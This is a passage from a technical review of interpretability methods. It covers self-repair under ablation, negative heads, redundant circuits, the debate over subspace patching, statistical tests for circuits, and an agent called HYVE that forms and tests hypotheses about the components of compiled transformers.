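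Rushing and Nanda found that on more varied text, backup heads sometimes copy names even when the model is intact. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. The broader idea behind this is that each layer improves on a running guess, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. They also note evidence against it. For example, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way.

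They also found a cause that involves no other head or MLP. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head that agrees with the other components usually makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number makes the remaining components larger. By their rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most. For one head in Pythia-160M, the rescaling enlarged the remaining components on 91% of those tokens when they resampled the head's output and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

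MLP neurons can behave like negative heads. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M and found that different prompts tended to involve different neurons.

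### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues first saw backup behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer while the model was recalling a fact, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the top prediction's logit lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

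McGrath and colleagues had been trying to automate ablation with an algorithm like ACDC. They warned that ranking components by how much damage their removal causes partly reflects how the damaged model behaves, rather than how the intact model works.

Rushing and Nanda then removed single heads while several models processed ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They thought this was a less serious problem for finding circuits than it sounds, because a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so even a large underestimate rarely changes which ones a search keeps. The underestimate is a bigger problem when testing a hypothesis that predicts the size of an effect.

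Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements in larger models, in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. In GPT-2 XL, they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name on John and Mary prompts. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, weaker suppression supplied 0.32, other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and rescaling supplied most of the rest.

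They also compared six Pythia models, removing enough heads from each to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, so it ended up slightly better than before. The 12-billion-parameter model restored about 0.12, partly because it had less suppression to release (about 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model). Ablation may therefore be less misleading in larger models, but these results cover a single task, and the decline in restoration with model size was not perfectly steady.

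Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers weakened these neurons' signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed at every step. If a unit switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, most contributions changed along a straight line:

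contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is neutral, and −1 when it is replaced by the signal for the opposite verdict. "Own" is the unit's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the signal. The backup head in the example above would have own = 1.5 and γ = −1.2, so it would contribute 0.3 when the signal is normal, 0.9 at half strength and 1.5 when the signal is neutral.

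Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and for 52 of them it was negative. The fitted lines also predicted held-out measurements at half strength, which is good evidence against a sudden switch. In GPT-2 small's John and Mary circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the formula, all with negative slopes. The researchers conclude that the reported backup is the release of opposition that was already present. But a negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the signal weakens, which is also true of a backup head that normally contributes almost nothing. The formula describes how the response grows and is consistent with both kinds of head.

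Components oppose one another in undamaged models too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote and adjusts the correction to the strength of that layer's output. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the self-repair there. In the five families with this pattern, it is another reason to expect that removing a layer will also remove some of the opposition to it.

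### Components that work against the behaviour

A search for components that help with a task can miss a negative head. In the example, removing the negative head alone would raise the logit difference from 4 to 5 if nothing else changed. A search that keeps only components whose removal lowers the score would therefore discard it, even though the head does suppress the right name and this rise is what we would expect from removing it. McDougall and colleagues warn that such methods give an unfaithful picture of the model. Ranking components by the size of the change, in either direction, partly fixes the problem.

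Self-repair can also hide what negative heads do. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 lowers the logit of a predicted word, which leaves less for the other negative head, 11.10, to suppress. Head 11.10 often suppresses the word more strongly when a researcher removes 10.7, so the logit rises by less than the amount 10.7 had subtracted.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A model may also contain more than one set of connections, or edges, that can do a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits while penalising any edge that an earlier search had used. It found two circuits for the John and Mary task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Over 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

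If two circuits that can each do the task both operate in the intact model, removing part of one may do no harm, which makes a correct claim about that part seem false. Chen and colleagues think this differs from backup behaviour because the alternative circuits are already active before any damage. Their main test shows that each circuit can do the task when the rest of the model contributes nothing, which is a very unusual state for the model. It doesn't establish that both circuits are active in the intact model.

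Their smallest circuit has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 works against the right name in the intact model. A plausible explanation is that the head has no information about where to attend, so it spreads its attention evenly and suppresses every word. It would then suppress "Mary", which appears twice, more than "John". If so, the circuit reaches the right answer through a mechanism that the full model doesn't normally use.

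Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that no single edge is indispensable. The result is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, and removing any one of them breaks that chain.

The number of alternative circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times and required only the right answer, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their edges. When they required the circuits to match the model's probabilities for every word, the lowest overlap was 34%. A stricter standard therefore removes some, but far from all, of the apparent redundancy.

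### Reading the direct effect

The simplest remedy is to measure what a head writes to the output in a run with no components removed. In the example, this gives the correct figure of 3, because the other heads have nothing to compensate for. But the method misses heads that affect the output through later components, such as the S-Inhibition Heads. It can also exaggerate a head's importance: if a later neuron always cancels 70% of what a head writes, the head's influence on the answer is only 30% of its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues made a similar point about late MLPs.

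### Removing components in groups

If two heads can replace each other, removing only one hides what it does, but removing both reveals their effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the Name Movers and their backups together in GPT-2 small did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The same problem occurs in models that process images as well as text. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied cases where an image conflicts with what a model has learned, and removed the heads that favour the learned answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 of these heads changed the answer in many cases, but in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one head alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. The heads may each contribute part of the effect, without any of them compensating when another is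 removed.

Knowing which heads to remove together is hard, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids trying them all by starting from a set of heads the researcher already considers important. It removes each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model without that set, and ranks these heads by how much larger the effect is the second time.

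This method identified the known backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. A completely inactive backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of the intact model, so improving those measurements can't solve the problem. However, the researcher has to remove the right set of heads first. When the team removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the average score fell to 0.40. On a wider range of mechanisms, the ranking correlated only weakly with measured repair, at 0.12 on average.

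### Freezing what comes later

A researcher can also remove a head and hold later components at their normal outputs so they can't compensate. Gupta and colleagues did this in the Pythia models. The table shows the loss in logit difference on the John and Mary task. A negative loss means the model did better after the removal.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with nothing frozen | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and negative heads frozen |
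|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, freezing both groups recovered nearly all of the hidden effect. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss was twice the removed contribution. A frozen head keeps its output from the undamaged run, and later components respond to that output, so freezing can overstate the removed heads' importance as well as correct an underestimate. Freezing every later component avoids this but measures only the direct effect again.

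Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing only the rescaling step, which is a much smaller change. They also suggest patching selected paths instead of whole components, and avoiding zero ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, freezing the rescaling raised the score for finding backup heads from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Learning a gate for every head

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adjusts all the heads together instead of removing them one at a time. It multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trains the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible while keeping the model's weights fixed. It then continues the training in two separate versions, one that gently pushes every gate towards 1 and one that pushes every gate towards 0.

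A facilitating head helps with the task, so its gate stays open in both versions. An interfering head hurts performance, so its gate stays closed in both. An irrelevant head doesn't affect performance, so its gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed. If G⁺ is the gate's value after the push towards 1 and G⁻ is its value after the push towards 0, the three scores are G⁻ for facilitation, 1 − G⁺ for interference and G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) for irrelevance. The table gives invented values for three heads.

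| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Interfering | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Irrelevant | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

This method can find components that work against a behaviour, and it doesn't need matched pairs of prompts. Nam and colleagues used it on Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, on grammar, common sense and mathematics tasks. Opening and closing individual gates changed performance in the direction expected from the three classes.

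But a head's class often changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the training from a different random start. Across all the tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs. For grammar, fewer than 2% were facilitating in every run, compared with 18% to 38% for mathematics. Redundancy would produce this pattern. If two heads can replace each other, training that pushes gates towards 0 can close either gate as long as the other stays open, so the same head may be facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the next. Nam and colleagues therefore recommend several runs, and in one comparison they used each head's highest facilitation score. The gates also shrink outputs towards zero, so they share some of the problems of zero ablation.

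The three classes describe whether a head helps, but Nam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain what it computes. A variant of the method comes a little closer to explaining this by training the gates to preserve one ability while destroying another. In one test, the gates were trained to stop a model from inferring a task from ten examples while still letting it follow a written instruction for the same task. On a task left out of training, accuracy with examples fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero. The closed gates identify heads that the model needs for learning from examples, and a researcher could then test what each one does.

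## When does a wrong hypothesis pass the test?

A wrong hypothesis usually passes because the experiment would have given the same result under a different account of the component, or with a different component. This error is easier to miss than the rejection of a true hypothesis, which self-repair can cause, because a researcher who gets the predicted result has less reason to keep looking.

### Features that always occur together

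In the running example, in which John and Mary go to the store and Mary gives the milk, Mary is the repeated name, the giver and the most recent name. Suppose a head attends to "Mary" from the final "to". A researcher might conclude that it does so because the name is repeated, but it could equally be because Mary is the giver or the most recent name.

The usual tests don't distinguish between these accounts. If John gives the milk instead, all three predict that the head will attend to "John". Causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between prompts that are equivalent under a hypothesis, gives all three the same score because each groups the prompts in the same way. The researcher needs prompts for which the accounts make different predictions, such as those in the lower rows of this table, rather than more sentences of the same kind.

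| Prompt | Repeated name | Giver | Most recent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running example, in which Mary gives the milk | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| After Mary parked Mary's car, John gave a bottle of milk to | Mary | John | John |
| John, who had arrived with Mary, gave a bottle of milk to | none | John | Mary |
| After Mary parked Mary's car, John, who had arrived with Alice, gave a bottle of milk to | Mary | John | Alice |

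The last prompt alone separates all three accounts, but it is the least like the original sentences, so the model might process it with different heads. The two shorter prompts are closer to the originals, and together they also separate the accounts.

The AI agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* wrote prompts of this kind for the John and Mary task. To check whether a head responds only to giving, it tried the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". To check whether the head needs people's names, it replaced the two people with a company and a client.

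Some features are hard to separate because they occur together in the language itself. Rare words, for example, tend to be longer than common ones and are more often capitalised. To vary only word frequency, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used lowercase words and matched their lengths across four frequency bands, which left 703 words in each. It had to leave the rarest band out of the main comparison because only 97 of that band's words were lowercase, and these were mostly long. Matching made the comparison fairer, but the results apply only to words selected this way.

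### Leaving out a component that works against the behaviour

A circuit can score well because two omissions cancel out. For example, if head A adds 3 to the logit difference, head B adds 2, and a negative head subtracts 2, the full model's logit difference is 3. A circuit with only head A also gives 3, assuming each head contributes the same amount whichever others are present.

| Heads in the proposed circuit | Logit difference | Share of the full model's |
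|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100% |
| A and B | 5 | 167% |
| A and the negative head | 1 | 33% |
| All three | 3 | 100% |

A researcher who proposes only head A gets a perfect score despite missing two of the three heads. Adding either missing head alone makes the score worse, so a search that adds one head at a time would stop at A.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found a sign of this problem in a real circuit. They removed edges from Wang and colleagues' John and Mary circuit, starting with those that mattered least, and measured how far the circuit's scores were from the full model's. The gap sometimes shrank as the circuit lost edges. Shi and colleagues mention the negative heads as a possible reason but did not trace the effect to particular edges.

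One remedy is to remove each omitted component from the full model and look for changes in either direction, as in the search for negative heads. Another is to compare the circuit with the model on each prompt. If the negative head subtracts 3 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, the full model's logit difference is 2 on the first half and 4 on the second. Head A alone still gives 3 every time, so it matches the model's average but is off by 1 on every prompt.

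### Roles that don't hold on other text

An earlier study of the John and Mary task in Pythia-160M labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did not consistently find that the head attended to the previous token, so the researchers checked it on 150 texts from the Pile, Pythia's training data. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

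A head with no preference would rarely attend most to the previous token, except in very short texts, so 42% suggests that the label is partly right. But someone who used the label to predict where the head attends most would be wrong more often than right. A better description would specify when the head attends to the previous token and what it does the rest of the time.

The same study found a similar problem in LLaMA-7B on a task where the model reads a prompt such as "The apple is in box C, the cat is in box D" and has to say what a box contains. Earlier researchers had described a large group of heads as fetching the right object, but the AI systems in the study found that several of these heads did not consistently behave this way.

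The obvious remedy is to test the label on ordinary text and on other versions of the task. But researchers who find a different circuit on the new inputs may wrongly conclude that the model uses a different mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this inference in Pythia models that were copying sequences of rare or common words. The circuits for rare words were consistently larger, which could suggest a special mechanism. But as described earlier, edges found with one group of words also helped with the others. The researchers also swapped internal activations between runs on rare and common words and found them interchangeable.

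They then checked that their method could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring the model to copy a word from the prompt and the other to recall a memorised pair. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the method correctly found differences in both the circuits' edges and what the circuits could do. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, although the researchers could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

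### Activating a route the model doesn't normally use

Components often carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a component's activation. If v is a direction of length one, and p is how far an activation extends along it, then

patched activation = original activation + (p from the other prompt − p from the original prompt) × v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing an activation only along a direction v can change the output as predicted even when the model doesn't store the relevant information along v.

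They illustrated the problem with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and it calculates its output as

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Nothing uses unit 1's output, and unit 2 is always zero in normal use, so the whole signal passes through unit 3. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run where the input is 5.

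| What the researcher patches | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2, completely | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the direction midway between units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch changes the output to 5, as patching unit 3 does, but leaves unit 3 unchanged. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the two runs. Patching along the midway direction splits this difference equally, adding 2 to unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and 2 to unit 2, which the output weight doubles. Unit 2 never has this value in normal use, so the patch creates a new route from input to output.

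Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They looked in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the main Name Mover Heads but contributes little to the John and Mary task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it has a chosen effect on the output. Here, the patch was meant to make the model behave as if the two opening names were swapped.

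In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the hidden activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the trained direction that lay in these dimensions and patched again. They made a similar comparison in the residual stream just after layer 8, where they removed the part that doesn't affect the three Name Movers' queries. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch eliminated. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

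| What the researchers patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, which is strong evidence that the MLP does not normally supply the position signal. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about names.

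The residual stream results were much more consistent. The direction trained there was also close to the direction that most changes where the Name Movers attend, with a similarity of 0.78 (about 0.03 is typical for two random directions), and the S-Inhibition Heads write along it. Makelov and colleagues recommend checks like these because they test whether the model normally uses the direction. The residual stream is also safer to search, because everything earlier layers have written at that position passes through it.

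In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the test for an illusion also flags good directions. In the toy network, they split unit 3's direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't. Patching only the first part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even unit 3 looks suspicious by this test.

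This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. In the patching formula above, rescaling it to length one, as the original study did, removes the discrepancy and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The output is also 5 for the suspicious midway direction, because with a single output only one direction is left after removing the disconnected part. So the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in their toy example, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles.

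Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a finding. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas their own DAS studies routinely reached much higher figures, such as about 85% in one study. Makelov and colleagues had already argued against this kind of objection. Several components usually contribute to a circuit's output, they said, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer. The objection also doesn't apply to their experiments on facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching a direction could change the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is from Paris to Rome. That effect also disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

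Both sides expect such directions to be common in MLPs, but disagree about what they reveal. Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about how a network represents information, which interpretability methods should be able to find. This is reasonable if the question is what could change the output. If the question is what the MLP does in normal use, the whole-MLP patch is more relevant, and it favours Makelov and colleagues. The disagreement did not prevent collaboration. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

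### Would random components do as well?

Removing almost any large group of heads changes a model's output, so a change alone doesn't show that the group is special. The closure test in Xu (2026), *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, compares a group of heads with five random groups of the same size. A group passes if removing it makes predictions worse and the damage stands out from that of the random groups.

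Xu found the groups by looking for heads that tend to concentrate their attention on the same texts. On ordinary text, Xu at first found no pattern in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Xu then divided the texts into four sets according to which MLPs the model used. In one set, the groups matched known types of head about three standard deviations better than they did when Xu divided the texts at random, so the match was probably not a coincidence.

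Xu then set the outputs of the 22 heads in the most distinct group to zero. The table compares the results with those for groups in two models without this routing.

| Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random groups | Change in the right word's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, 10 heads | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, 9 heads | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, 22 heads, on the texts where Xu found them | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
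| OLMoE, 22 heads, on the other texts | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

Removing the OLMoE group lowered the loss, and by much more than removing random groups did. A test that measured only the size of the effect would have counted these heads as a circuit, but Xu concluded that they were not one because the model predicted better without them.

The fall in the right word's logit on the discovery texts doesn't contradict this verdict, even though Xu's criteria count such a fall as damage. A logit matters only relative to the other words' logits, and since the loss improved, those must have fallen further overall. Accuracy on these texts barely changed. In Pythia 1B, however, accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the damage was real even though the average loss hardly moved.

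The OLMoE result comes from only one model of its type and from replacing outputs with zeros, which can have side effects of its own. Five random groups are also too few to show how much random results vary. In OLMo 1B, the loss result was 36 standard deviations from the random average, partly because the five groups happened to give very similar results.

Xu also found that a head can show a clear attention pattern before it is useful. Early in Pythia 1B's training, the heads that would later count as previous-token heads already attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to a typical position, but removing them did not make predictions worse. Someone who checked only their attention would have accepted the label and might have assumed the model was already using them.

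*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* used many more random groups. It studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. The researchers scored heads by their attention to the part of an image a question is about, a kind of score earlier studies had used to find "visual heads". They tried 12 versions of the score and took the top 100 heads from each.

The first test presented the model with four photographs in a grid and forced a selected group of heads to attend to one of them. If the heads guide the answer, directing them to the correct photograph should make the right answer more likely than directing them to a wrong one. This worked for many of the selected groups, but it worked about as well for random groups of heads from the same layers. One selected group raised the probability of the right answer by 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for its random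 counterparts.

Individual random groups ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. A researcher who compared the selected heads with only one random group, as two earlier studies had done, could therefore have reached almost any conclusion. To express how unusual a selected group is, the researchers used

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

where R is the number of random groups and b is the number that score at least as high as the selected one. With 5 random groups, the lowest possible value is 0.17, so even a group that beats all of them could easily have done so by luck. With 20 groups the minimum is 0.048, and with 250 it is 0.004.

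In the second test, the researchers stopped the heads from attending to the image. Doing this to the same group that had steered no better than random lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.126, while the average effect across 250 random groups was close to zero. Groups chosen to cause general damage lowered it by no more than 0.025. So these heads seem necessary for the model to use the image, but the evidence doesn't show that they are a special way to steer its answer. The researchers tested steering mainly at the very high strength used in earlier work, and a small trial at a lower strength suggested that some of the selected groups might steer better than random ones at that strength.

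### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi and colleagues turned comparisons like these into five formal tests. Each starts from a null hypothesis, a statement the researcher keeps unless the data are clearly inconsistent with it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it means |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the full model on roughly half the prompts (40% to 60%) | The circuit does not perform like the model |
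| Independence | The scores of the model without the circuit are unrelated to the full model's scores | The rest of the model still has information relevant to the task |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge has a larger effect than removing an irrelevant edge does, more than 90% of the time | The circuit has an unnecessary edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the model better than a random circuit does, at most 90% of the time | The circuit is unusually faithful |
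| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one, at most 90% of the time | The circuit is unusually important |

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues estimated how much removing an irrelevant edge changes the score. They added a random path to the circuit to supply irrelevant edges, removed one of those edges and recorded the change in score. They repeated this at least 1,000 times.

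In the first three tests, a circuit passes if the researcher cannot reject the null hypothesis, so a bad circuit passes more easily when prompts are few or scores are noisy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens. In the last two tests, a circuit passes only if the researcher rejects the null hypothesis, so weak data make it harder to pass.

They applied the tests to six known circuits. The table shows the results of the three stricter tests.

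| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a two-layer model | fail | pass | pass |
| John and Mary | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the Python circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges had a significant effect. The other circuits from trained models failed equivalence by wide margins. The John and Mary circuit outscored the full model on only 24% of prompts, and the Greater-Than circuit on 7%. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the edges in the John and Mary circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, without making either noticeably less faithful.

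The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The John and Mary and Greater-Than circuits matched the model more closely than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges did. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than removing random edges outside that circuit.

When Shi and colleagues ran the removal test with values from corrupted prompts, removing the John and Mary or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the values come from corrupted prompts.

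None of the five tests can detect a wrong description of what a component does. Suppose someone swapped Wang and colleagues' descriptions of the Name Mover Heads and the S-Inhibition Heads without changing any edges. Both descriptions would be wrong, but the circuit would get the same results on all five tests, because the tests use only the edges and the model's scores. To test the descriptions in a similar way, a researcher would have to use each one to predict the results of new interventions, then check whether those predictions are more accurate than predictions from rival descriptions, including the descriptions of other heads.

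## Can AI agents form and test these hypotheses, and how would we know?

McDougall and colleagues needed a two-week sprint and a much longer period of checking to explain head 10.7. An AI agent (a language model that can run code and choose its next step) might do similar work on every component of a circuit for a few dollars. Agents can already write plausible descriptions of heads and MLPs. It is harder to tell whether a description is right and whether the agent reached it by experiment or by guessing.

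### How HYVE studies a component

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). It starts where ACDC stops, with a circuit that someone has already found. HYVE receives a list of the circuit's components and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, then studies one component at a time:

1. **Observe.** The agent plans what to measure, writes code to measure it and summarises the result. It can look at attention patterns and activations but can't change anything yet.
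2. **Hypothesise.** It states what the component computes, which tokens or positions it works on, and what it passes on.
3. **Intervene.** It designs a test, such as an ablation or a patch, and runs it. Then it decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. If the result is ambiguous, its instructions are to prefer "refute".
4. **Revise.** If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent notes which part was wrong and returns to step 2.

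The agent has up to five attempts to get its code working at each stage, and up to three hypotheses per component. If none survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. After studying every component, it briefly describes each one, labels it from a fixed list, and describes what the whole model does. It sees the list only at this point, so the labels can't influence its hypotheses.

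One of the test models reads a row of letters and reports, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c x a", the answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its circuit has an MLP in the first layer and a head in the second. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the MLP's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart from each other. HYVE guessed that the MLP marks whether a letter is "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, and then did the reverse. The two patches had 97% and 99% of the full effect, which supports the guess.

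The head was harder. An agent correctly wrote that the head computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mostly to the "x" positions. The head attends equally to every position so far and averages the MLP's marks, which are 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. If "x" had twice the weight of the other letters, the result for "c x a" would be 2/4 instead of the correct 1/3. One test plan for this head was to replace its output with an average and see whether the fractions went wrong. That test can show that the head matters for the fraction, but not whether it attends equally to every position.

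### Models whose components have known roles

Nobody knows for certain what every component of a trained language model does, so Khan and colleagues needed models whose components have known functions. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 tiny transformers that do simple tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. The transformers' circuits have 163 components in total.

The roles are known because each model was compiled from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. The compiler, Tracr, which Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC, assigned each step of the program to a known head or MLP.

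Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, therefore trained a new transformer to match the internal computation of each compiled one. The training applies interchange interventions and adjusts the weights until the model gives the answers that the program predicts. It also penalises the model when components outside the intended circuit affect the answer. The resulting transformer behaves more like an ordinary trained model but has the same known circuit.

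Khan and colleagues traced each component back to its step in the program, wrote a reference description for it, and gave it one of five labels. They left out InterpBench's two models of the John and Mary task because an agent might remember the published answer.

| Label | Type of component | What it does | Number in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | transforms one input at each position | 72 |
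| Combiner | MLP | merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | detects a property of a token | 15 |
| Aggregator | head | summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Router | head | moves content from one position to another | 11 |

The labels are fairly easy to guess. Calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without running anything.

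### Good plans and broken code

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models. The description score in the table is 1 for a correct description of a component, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored each description, and the lower score counted. Their scores agreed well with those of human raters on a sample.

| Model running HYVE | Labels right | Description score | Descriptions of the whole task right | Code that ran without error |
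|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The best label score, 79%, is only 15 points above the simple guessing rule. Qwen scored 67%, barely above the rule, and its descriptions were mostly wrong. The description score is therefore a better guide to how much the agents understood, and the highest description score was 0.59.

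The agents had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. Khan and colleagues checked 17 components by hand and found that, for each of the three stronger models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed. Human raters scored the test plans from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4's scored highest at 1.71, followed by Gemini's at 1.41 and Claude's at 1.24. But GPT-5.4's code failed about half the time, so many of its good tests produced no evidence. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans more often tested only part of the hypothesis. The raters agreed much less about plans than about descriptions, so the smaller differences in plan scores may not mean much.

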